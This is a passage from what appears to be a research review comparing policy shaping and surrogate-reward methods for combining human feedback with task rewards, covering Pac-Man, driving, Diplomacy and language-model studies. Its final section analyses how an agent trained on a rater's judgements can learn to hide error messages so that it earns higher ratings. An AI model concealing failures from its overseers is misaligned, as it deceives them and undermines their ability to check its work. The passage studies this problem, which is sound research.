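| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People who heard that silence would mean "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People who heard that silence would mean "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People's labels raised the score by 36 points on the first board and 59 on the second, compared with 18 on each for the simulated teacher. This simulated teacher, like the one used by Yu and colleagues, marked moves from other winning strategies as bad.

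The published margins of error are too narrow because they were calculated as if 30 runs with the same volunteer's labels were 30 independent results. Even if all the variation came from differences between the 26 volunteers, the 95% margins would be about 6 points on the first board and 22 on the second, still well below people's leads of 18 and 41 points over the simulated teacher.

#### What silence means

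The volunteers left an average of 30% of moves unlabelled. Cederborg and colleagues told half of them that Pac-Man would treat silence as a sign that it had made no mistake, and that they should press "correct" only when sure that a move was the best one. With these instructions, scores fell to about the simulated teacher's level, perhaps because people stopped labelling moves that were merely good, which left the agent with less information.

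Changing how the agent interpreted silence worked better. An agent that counted silence as "good" learned faster, even with labels from people who had been told that silence meant "bad". However, the moves in the videos were better than random, and an artificial set of labels that marked them all "good" worked better than one that marked them all "bad". Part of the benefit of counting silence as "good" may therefore come from the videos.

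Silence may also depend on what people expect of the agent. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) tested the prediction that people would correct a robot according to how much they trusted it, and found strong evidence for the opposite. It suggests that people expect a lot from a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. If so, silence is weaker evidence of approval when the robot is incompetent.

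Labels have a similar problem because people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy, according to 2017 research described in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A trainer might praise a clumsy turn when the agent is a beginner and criticize the same turn a week later. The algorithm COACH allows for this by treating a label as a judgement of whether the action was better than the agent's usual behaviour. Advise would cancel the praise against the criticism and treat the turn as if it had received no feedback.

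Cederborg and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again, which would violate Advise's assumption that labels are independent.

### Ten volunteers guide four kinds of agent

Yu and colleagues came closest to comparing policy-side and reward-side methods using human teachers. Ten volunteers guided agents in Pac-Man and cart-pole, and each completed five runs of 60 to 90 minutes. A display showed them the share of steps they had guided so far, with a target of 1%. They gave most of their guidance early, because early advice worked far better than advice spread over the whole run or saved for the end. They could also slow the game down, and the program could repeat their last instruction while it still applied.

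In Pac-Man, action biasing and control sharing, which influence the agent's choice of action, generally did better than reward shaping and Q augmentation. The adaptive agent, which could switch between all four methods, did best and used action biasing most often. In cart-pole, the individual methods did only slightly better than ordinary Q-learning. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the continuous movement, which makes the task tiring to guide and leads to mistakes.

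The Pac-Man result favours methods that resemble policy shaping, but Yu and colleagues report no statistical test, and the 50 runs came from only ten people. The volunteers also wanted to win, which was what the task reward encouraged. Even if they had wanted something else, the experiment could not have shown how each method handles lasting disagreement, because the agents reduced the weight on human guidance to zero by the end of training.

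### Criticism compared with instructions

The volunteers in Cederborg and colleagues' experiment never saw what the agent did with their labels. For *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) had 24 people train two agents live and then asked them about the experience. The participants were 18 to 62 years old, and none were machine-learning experts. They included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran, according to an earlier version of the paper (Krening, 2018).

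The agents had to find an injured person in a simple Minecraft-style world and take him to the exit while avoiding radiation. One agent used policy shaping. People commented aloud on what it had just done, and software classified each remark as positive or negative. The other agent understood only the instructions "up", "down", "left" and "right". It followed each instruction immediately and for several steps, then followed it again whenever it returned to those places, unless a newer instruction had replaced it. Both agents used Bayesian Q-learning wherever they had no human input. Each person trained both agents, in random order, and stopped when satisfied or unwilling to continue.

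| Measure | Which agent did better | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Instructions | 0.005 |
| Clarity about how the agent used the input | Instructions | 0.00001 |
| Speed of response | Instructions | 0.000002 |
| Perceived intelligence | Instructions | 0.0001 |
| Doing the task as the person intended | Instructions | 0.035 |
| Average task reward | Instructions | 0.0000003 |
| Training time | Instructions | 0.0008 |
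| Number of comments or instructions | No significant difference | 0.26 |

This result clearly favors instructions, but it is little evidence about whether multiplying policies is a good idea. "Left" picks out one of the four moves, while "bad" only counts against one. The policy-shaping agent also depended on language software trained on film reviews to decide whether a remark was praise, a step the other agent didn't need. A fairer test of the algorithms would give both agents the same kind of input.

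The reasons people were frustrated are more relevant to disagreement. Krening and Feigh found that people were frustrated when they felt powerless, when they couldn't understand the agent's choices, when instructions were complicated, and when the agent didn't respond immediately. They had also found that an agent that follows advice only some of the time is more frustrating, because it seems to be ignoring the person.

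Policy shaping often behaves this way. Suppose the delivery robot's task policy gives north a probability of 0.9 and the observer presses "wrong" for north once. With C = 0.8, the robot still goes north 69% of the time. It has weighted her label as Bayes' rule requires, but she probably thinks the button doesn't work.

#### The price of obedience

Krening and Feigh distinguish between using people to speed up training and letting them decide how an agent does its task. An agent that keeps learning from the task reward may follow a person's instructions at first and later abandon them for behavior that earns more reward. This is fine if the instructions were only meant to speed up training, but it can baffle someone who wanted the agent to do the task their way.

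In one simulated example, the shortest route passed next to the radiation, took 10 steps and earned 102 points. When given four instructions to keep clear of the radiation, the agent took 12 steps and earned 100 points. Losing two points to follow the instructions seems reasonable.

However, the method doesn't limit how much reward the agent gives up. At the fork in the road, it would obey an observer who said "south" whether the sand was slow, which would lose it 5 points, or a trap, which would lose it 195. The feature that people liked would make the agent unsafe when its teacher was mistaken.

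Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, report that in earlier work, on a task where nothing was hidden, teachers' satisfaction correlated strongly with quick responses and adherence to advice. They expected these findings not to carry over to tasks with hidden parts, where teachers are also more likely to give bad advice without knowing it.

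### A car on a slippery road

Gong and Zhang tested Explicable Policy Search in a case where people's expectations conflict with what works. A simulated car is driving on a highway when the car ahead suddenly slows down. The agent can accelerate, brake, do nothing, or steer left or right. Braking works well on a dry road but badly in sleet, where the agent earns the highest return by immediately steering into another lane.

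Gong and Zhang recruited 15 trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded one who failed a check involving a collision. The trainers rated the importance of four driving factors on a five-point scale. Distance to the car in front averaged 4.57, keeping in lane 3.78, average speed 3.42, and speed relative to nearby cars 3.28. Gong and Zhang used these ratings as the weights in the task reward, so the reward reflected the trainers' stated priorities. This should leave the trainers' beliefs about braking as the main source of conflict.

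The trainers watched the car brake on a dry road. Gong and Zhang then told them it was sleeting and asked which of several clips best matched what they expected. Twelve of the 14 chose one where the brakes worked well. Gong and Zhang attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of things that come easily to mind. The trainers' expectation was wrong for this simulation, but it's less clear that it was biased, since they had just seen this car brake well and couldn't have known how slippery the simulated sleet was.

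The trainers then compared pairs of clips. One agent learned from these comparisons alone, using the method of Christiano and colleagues. Another used Explicable Policy Search with λ = 2, and a third learned only from the task reward. Gong and Zhang told 15 new people that it was sleeting and asked them to rate the agents' driving from 1 to 10. They received 11 valid responses. The table gives the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets.

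| Agent | What it did | Rating | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable Policy Search | Braked, then changed lane | 7.6 (2.4) | 11.0 |
| Comparisons only | Braked and stayed in lane, getting dangerously close to the car in front | 5.9 (2.2) | 9.6 |
| Task reward only | Changed lane immediately | 5.0 (2.3) | 11.9 |

Explicable Policy Search earned 0.9 points less return than the task-only agent and received the highest rating. It was designed to find this kind of compromise, and the false expectation came from real people.

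#### How strong the result is

Gong and Zhang found a significant difference among the three agents using a one-way analysis of variance (p = 0.037). This test assumes that all 33 ratings are independent, but the same 11 people rated all three agents. A test for repeated ratings would compare each person's ratings of the three agents, and could give a stronger or weaker result depending on whether people who rated one agent highly tended to rate the others highly too.

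The test also doesn't show which agents differ. A rough check using the published averages and standard deviations, again treating the ratings as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the gap of 2.6 between Explicable Policy Search and the task-only agent. For the gap of 1.7 between Explicable Policy Search and the comparisons-only agent, the p-value is about 0.10. With separate raters for each agent, a study would need about 30 people per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 1.7.

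It is also unclear what the ratings measure. If people had rated how well the driving matched their expectations, the comparisons-only agent should have done best, since it learned only from expectations. Raters could see how close it came to the other car and may have marked it down for that. The task-only agent may have scored badly because, as Gong and Zhang suggest, people wrongly thought it could have braked. But people may also dislike sudden lane changes, and the four importance ratings may not have captured how much.

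High ratings from people who falsely believe the brakes work can't show that the driving is safe, because these people have no reason to rate a car lower for relying on its brakes. If a car that brakes first crashed once in 50 runs, raters who watched one of the other 49 would give it the same score as a car that never crashes. Gong and Zhang call the explicable agent's behaviour safe, and its return is some evidence for this, but they don't report how often each agent crashed.

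The experiments with people didn't include policy shaping either. It would have been easy to add, because the car had only five discrete actions, so there were no bell curves to multiply. The claim that policy shaping is "ill-posed" under disagreement therefore rests on a simulated observer. If policy shaping had failed with people too, the claim would have had some support from human feedback.

### What surprises do to trust and teamwork

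Gong and Zhang justify explicable behaviour by appealing to trust and teamwork, but the driving study measured neither. Several 2025 studies measure one or the other, though none compares policy shaping with surrogate rewards.

In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people read short scenarios in which someone gave a robot an unsafe command, then rated the robot's possible responses on seven-point scales. Trust averaged 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern about harm, and 6.20 when it refused and proposed a safer alternative. So a robot can go against a person's wishes without losing trust.

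These readers probably recognized the danger from the description, but the observer at the fork thinks the sandy road is safe. She would see a refusal as a mistake unless the robot could convince her otherwise. Both kinds of refusal in the study also came with a reason or an alternative, so the ratings can't show how people react to a robot that silently does something else. A robot using Explicable Policy Search gives no reasons when it overrides someone. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that a real system would have to explain why it ignored a user's preferences.

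A study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) compared robots that understood their partner's attitude to risk with robots that mistook a cautious person for a risk-taker, or the reverse. In simulated trials, the mistaken robots behaved more surprisingly from the person's point of view. The researchers argue that such a robot would also seem less able to achieve the person's goals, and they ran trials with people that measured trust by survey. Gong and Zhang's own experiments with simulated observers left out this kind of disagreement, which is about preferences.

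People's beliefs about a partner may affect teamwork even when the partner is competent. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams performed worse with a teammate they believed was an AI than with only human members, although a human expert was secretly controlling it. The gap grew as the task became harder. Expectation alone may explain this, but the researchers also point to poor adaptation to the team's communication under stress. The experiment didn't vary whether the teammate acted as people expected, so it doesn't show whether more explicable behaviour would have helped.

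### The missing comparison

A search found no experiment in which people taught both a policy-shaping agent and a surrogate-reward agent while the people's expectations conflicted with the task reward. The table-setting robot experiment in Safe Explicable Policy Search involved such a conflict, but its comparison did not include a policy-shaping agent.

The driving task would be a good place to start. Both agents could learn from the same trainers' comparisons, and researchers could tune the weight on human feedback with equal care for both. Raters would need to see many runs, including any crashes, and researchers would need to report the crash rate separately from the ratings.

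They could also ask for ratings before and after telling people the car's stopping distance on sleet. If people then rated the immediate lane change much higher, their earlier dislike of it probably came from a false belief about the brakes. If they still disliked it, they would probably have a real preference for staying in lane, and the designer would have to decide how much weight to give it.

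## Evidence from game-playing, driving and language models

Large trained systems often combine a score to maximise with a model of how people behave. Their builders can keep the two separate and combine them each time the system acts, which resembles policy shaping, or add a human term to the objective before training, which resembles a surrogate reward. In games and driving, however, the human data are recordings of what people did, not reports of what they would expect of a machine.

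### Adding a human policy to search

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted agents that were both strong and human-like. Neural networks that imitate chess or Go players predict human moves well but play worse than strong players. Programs that learn by playing against themselves are much stronger, but people find many of their moves hard to understand.

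For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used an imitation network to guide a tree search of possible continuations. A constant, c_puct, sets how strongly the search favours moves that the network predicts a person would play. When c_puct is very high, the search copies the network, and when it is near zero, the search picks the move with the highest estimated value. In between, the search approximately maximises estimated value minus a KL penalty for departing from the imitation policy, so c_puct has much the same effect as λ.

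| Share of human moves predicted | Network alone | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go, professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

At some settings, the search won over 90% of its games against the network alone and also predicted human moves better than the network did. It was less human-like than the network only at the lowest setting. The human policy and the goal of winning hardly conflict here, because the recorded players were also trying to win.

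Conflict is more likely in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres in Europe. They all move at the same time and need each other's support to make progress. Jacob and colleagues used the "no-press" version, where players can't talk and have to cooperate through their moves alone. On each turn, their agent maximises

expected score − λ D(π‖τ),

where π is its own policy and τ is the policy of a network that imitates people. It simulates the turn many times to work out what all seven players might do, and its policy approaches

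π ∝ τ × exp(Q/λ).

Explicable Policy Search has the same solution for a single decision. So a large, successful system multiplies a human policy by one derived from the task, at a fixed temperature.

With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without the human term and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. A little human influence therefore improved the task score, which can't happen at the fork in the road, because pleasing the observer there always lowers return. Against a mixed pool of agents, the agent scored 32.9% and the best unregularised search 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so chance could explain the difference.

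### Adding the human policy during training

Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent combined its components only when choosing a move. It looked one turn ahead and estimated the value of the resulting position with a network trained on human games. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) also used the human policy in training. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself, with the KL penalty applied to every player on every turn. Its values therefore estimate how the game will go if strong but fairly human-like players continue it. The policies in the street example did not share an assumption like this about what would happen next.

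Bakhtin and colleagues also replaced the single λ with a range. In training, each simulated player of Diplodocus-High drew a λ of 0.01 or 0.1, and each player of Diplodocus-Low drew 0.0001 or 0.1. In a real game, the agent assumes that players' λs lie between 0.0001 and 0.1, but uses 0.0001 for its own moves after the opening turn. It therefore uses the human policy mostly to predict what the other players will do. Diplodocus plays like a person only as far as this helps it to score, so a designer who values explicability for its own sake would need a higher λ for the agent's own moves.

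Bakhtin and colleagues compared training methods using the same search settings for every agent at evaluation. Agents trained without the human term scored far worse against six human-like opponents and were far worse at predicting human moves. One of them, DNVI, started from networks that imitated people but drifted away from human play during training.

This is good evidence for putting the human term into training. Diplodocus also multiplies policies, both in training and in play, so the result isn't evidence against multiplication. The other agents had learned their values, and which moves to consider, from games between players with unfamiliar habits. The search examines at most 30 likely moves per player, so a human policy added only during search can't restore a move that the network no longer proposes.

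In a tournament of 200 games, 62 people played against four agents, with one agent and six people in each game. The people knew that one player was an agent, but not which one. Seven equally good players would each average about 14.3%.

| Agent | How it trained | Average score (standard error) | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the human term, λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 27% (4) | 1 |
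| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with the human term, λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 26% (4) | 3 |
| BRBot | To beat a fixed imitation of people | 23% (4) | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% (3) | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the error margins are too wide to separate Diplodocus clearly from BRBot or the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, although DORA's method had reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and each picked one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

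### Cars that drive more like people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, used a similar penalty for simulated cars. They first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a driving policy to minimise

(1 − λ) × (loss on the task) + λ D(τ‖π),

where τ is again the human policy. The task reward was 1 for reaching a destination and 0 otherwise, and a car that crashed or left the road dropped out of the run. They tried nine values of λ between 0.001 and 0.2 and did best with 0.06. The table shows how each policy drove one car among recorded human drivers in 10,000 scenes that it hadn't seen in training.

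| Policy | Reached its goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Task reward only | 67.4% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Both, λ = 0.06 | 76.3% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The human term nearly halved collisions and raised the share of cars that reached their goals. On the training scenes, it also reduced the average distance from the human drivers' paths by about 60%. But it made cars leave the road more often, and increasingly so as λ rose. This is the clearest case in the driving work of human guidance conflicting with the task. The problem came partly from the human data. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the actions they had inferred from recordings, more than 12% of randomly chosen cars went off the road. The combined policy learned to ignore most of these bad actions but still copied some.

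The benefit also depended on the other cars on the road. When every car used the same policy, training from ten random starting points gave an average collision rate of 5.0% with the human term and 3.3% without it. Cars that share a policy can coordinate without driving like people.

#### The reversed divergence

The driving penalty, D(τ‖π), puts the agent's policy second, while Explicable Policy Search puts it first, using D(π‖π_H). Jacob and colleagues put the agent's policy second in chess and Go and first in Diplomacy, and found that the exact form didn't matter much for their purposes. The order can matter a great deal when people favour a dangerous action.

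In the two-route problem, let the robot maximise return − λ D(τ‖π), with λ = 4 and a human policy that goes south with probability 0.9. The best policy has the form

π(a) = λτ(a) / (μ − r(a)),

where μ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the slow version, μ is 96 and the robot goes south with probability 3.6/6, or 0.6, compared with 0.72 under Explicable Policy Search. In the trap version, it goes south with probability 0.018, or about once in 54 runs. Under Explicable Policy Search, the probability was about 6 in 10²¹.

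The driving penalty becomes infinite if the robot assigns zero probability to any action that people sometimes take, so the robot must keep a small chance of each one, however harmful. It can freely try actions that people never take, as long as it leaves some probability for theirs. A deployed system could remove the small chance of disaster by always taking its most likely action, but it would then no longer follow the policy that the penalty shaped.

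The driving methods also differ from a surrogate reward in that they apply the penalty to the choice in each state but leave it out of the reward from which the car learns its values. Whether the car will be able to drive normally on a road later therefore does not affect its choice of road.

#### Newer results with far more training

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with 20 billion simulated steps instead of 140 million. They set λ to 0.075 and added a 1-point penalty for colliding or leaving the road. Their main measure counts only collisions that the tested car caused, because recorded drivers can't swerve or brake to avoid it.

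| Human driving data | Collisions the car caused | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data was enough to cut the collisions that the car caused by about two-thirds. The remaining ones were also milder, with the share involving a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, beyond which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, falling from 23.3% without the human term to 2.0% with it. Ten minutes of data produced a much poorer imitation of human driving and more total collisions than using no human data. Cornelisse and colleagues kept λ the same throughout, so the poor imitation had the same weight as the good ones, whereas Advise with an accurate C would have given it less.

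Human-like driving reduced the task reward because cars took longer to reach the goal, averaging 64 steps with the human term and 38 without it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1-point goal is worth about 0.53 after 64 steps and 0.68 after 38, so the human term reduced the discounted reward for reaching the goal by roughly a fifth. The designers don't mind this, because they never wanted cars to race to their destinations. They use the discount factor to make learning work, and the human data corrected its unwanted side effect of making cars hurry.

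A system can drive like a person and still drive unsafely, though. SMART, a system that learned mainly by imitating 52 days of driving, matched human behaviour more closely than any of these cars but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. The cars with the human term also caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases in the 200 hardest scenes.

Both driving studies tested cars against recordings or simulated drivers, and Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still unclear how well the results transfer to real roads. Neither study tried policy shaping, which would multiply a finished driving policy by the human one, so they support adding a human term to training but can't show that this works better than policy shaping. The human policies also reflect what drivers did, and a passenger may expect something different from an autonomous car.

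### Multiplying whole answers and multiplying words

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train it on a reward learned from people's comparisons of answers, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to a reference model. If they have two such rewards, they can train one model on a weighted sum of them. They can also train a separate model for each reward and combine the models later, which lets users change the weights without retraining.

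Suppose T is the strength of the KL penalty, π_ref the reference model, and π_i a model that has learned reward R_i perfectly. The probability of a whole answer y is then

π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R_i(y)/T).

If the weights w_i add up to 1, multiplying these models gives

Π π_i(y)^w_i ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(Σ w_i R_i(y)/T).

Multiplying the separate models' probabilities for whole answers gives exactly the same solution as training one model on the weighted sum of the rewards, because choosing a whole answer is a single decision. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from this result, but using it directly would require summing the product over every possible answer. Their method instead multiplies the models' probabilities for the next token, takes the token with the highest product, and repeats.

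The shortcut can change the answer. Suppose someone asks how many tablets to take, and one model is trained to be helpful and another to be cautious. Both models start with "Ask" 40% of the time, always followed by "a pharmacist", and with "Take" the other 60%. After "Take", the helpful model continues with "two" 90% of the time and "none" 10% of the time, and the cautious model does the reverse. The table gives the models equal weight.

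| Answer | Helpful model | Cautious model | Product of whole answers | Product at each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| "Take two" | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| "Take none" | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Multiplying the two models' probabilities for whole answers ranks "Ask a pharmacist" highest, because it is the only answer that is reasonably likely under both. At the first word, however, both models give "Take" the highest probability, so a system that always picks the likeliest next word starts with "Take" and then faces a tie between "two" and "none". Rescaling the probabilities at each word hides the later conflict, which is the same error as in the street example.

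Shi and colleagues say that choosing word by word loses little performance. That is plausible when the models differ mainly in tone or detail, because an early word then rarely leads to a serious conflict.

### Combined models compared with joint training

Developers can also average the models' parameters, the numbers inside each network. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained copies of one model on different rewards and then took weighted averages of their parameters. They argue that this works because the copies stay close to their shared starting point. Their proof that the averages are approximately as good as joint training covers only a simplified case, where the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters and curve along the same directions.

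One study compared averaging finished models with joint training, which trains separate models on different weighted sums of two rewards, one for complete summaries and one for factual ones. It measured the area between each method's range of compromises and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and joint training scored 0.340, but on Reddit posts averaging was slightly ahead, with 1.176 against 1.186. These results suggest that combining finished models can work about as well as joint training when the rewards are fairly compatible, as they are here because a summary can be both complete and factual.

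Shi and colleagues compared all three methods. On Reddit summaries, multiplying next-token probabilities generally gave better compromises than parameter averaging or joint training. Since joint training directly optimises the weighted sum of rewards, its poorer result suggests that the training was imperfect. On an assistant task with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, multiplication beat parameter averaging for every pair of rewards, and achieved 12.8% more reward when all three counted equally.

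Joint training balanced harmlessness and humour better than multiplication did. These goals can conflict, since some jokes are funny partly because they are offensive, so the result fits the prediction that separately trained models combine less well when their goals conflict. But helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict too, and Shi and colleagues report no similar result for that pair, so the evidence for a general rule is thin. They also scored the answers with existing reward models rather than asking people.

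Shi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to be more careful with parameter averaging than with multiplication. Under the usual KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted reward may not be any weighted average of the separate models' parameters, even if every model has learned its own reward perfectly.

These comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with about 7 billion parameters, so the gaps may differ in the much larger models of 2026. All the rewards described qualities that people want in an answer, and none of the comparisons tested a case where a designer's task reward conflicted with a person's mistaken expectation.

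### When optimisation exploits a learned reward

Strong optimisation can find behaviour that a learned surrogate reward scores too highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with a "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained a new reward model on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against the new reward model while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts.

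The fitted curve for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the change in the gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and data. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero where log d = α/β, which is about 2.7 times as far from the starting model. Beyond that distance, optimisation has left the system worse than it was before training, even if the learned reward is still rising.

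Choosing a policy-based method doesn't avoid over-optimisation. It also occurs when a system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve for methods that adjust a language model directly to people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers, and correcting for its possible preference for long ones didn't stop the decline. A policy learned from an observer's comparisons, like the one Gong and Zhang used for policy shaping, could therefore be over-optimised in much the same way.

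It is less clear how much feedback an agent needs to avoid this. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data, and describes accurate scaling laws as a future goal. The designer of an explicable robot therefore has no established formula for how many comparisons make a given λ safe.

Explicable Policy Search has some protection against exploitation of its surrogate, because it keeps collecting comparisons and clips the surrogate. But it measures explicability with the same learned surrogate, which may score an odd manoeuvre higher than anything the observer expects. The KL penalty in Diplomacy and driving is harder to exploit, because its best value is zero, which the agent can reach only by copying the human policy. The human policy is learned from recordings, though, and can be wrong in situations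 they didn't cover.

### When raters cannot see what happened

The observer at the fork is wrong about what ice will do to the robot, but people who rate AI systems can also be wrong about what a system has already done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. A person who reads only the log has to guess whether an empty log means success or a hidden failure, and her feedback depends on that guess.

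Suppose a rater values a successful installation at 10 and a failed one at −10, and thinks an empty log hides a failure 10% of the time. She rates an empty log at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8. If installations actually fail half the time, an agent that shows its errors gets an average rating of 0, while one that hides them gets 8 for the same work. Hiding errors raises the agent's average rating unless the rater suspects failure at least as often as it happens.

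An agent would learn to hide errors from a human evaluator if it learned a reward from her ratings or a policy from her "right" and "wrong" labels. Asking what she expects could make matters worse, because a failure she never sees doesn't surprise her and so doesn't lower the agent's explicability (how well its behavior matches her expectations).

The task reward can correct this if it measures the outcome directly, for example by checking whether the software runs. The gain in task reward must still outweigh the benefit of hiding the error, so the size of λ matters here as well. If the task reward is computed from the same log that the human rater reads, both signals will reward concealment, and neither method will detect a disagreement.
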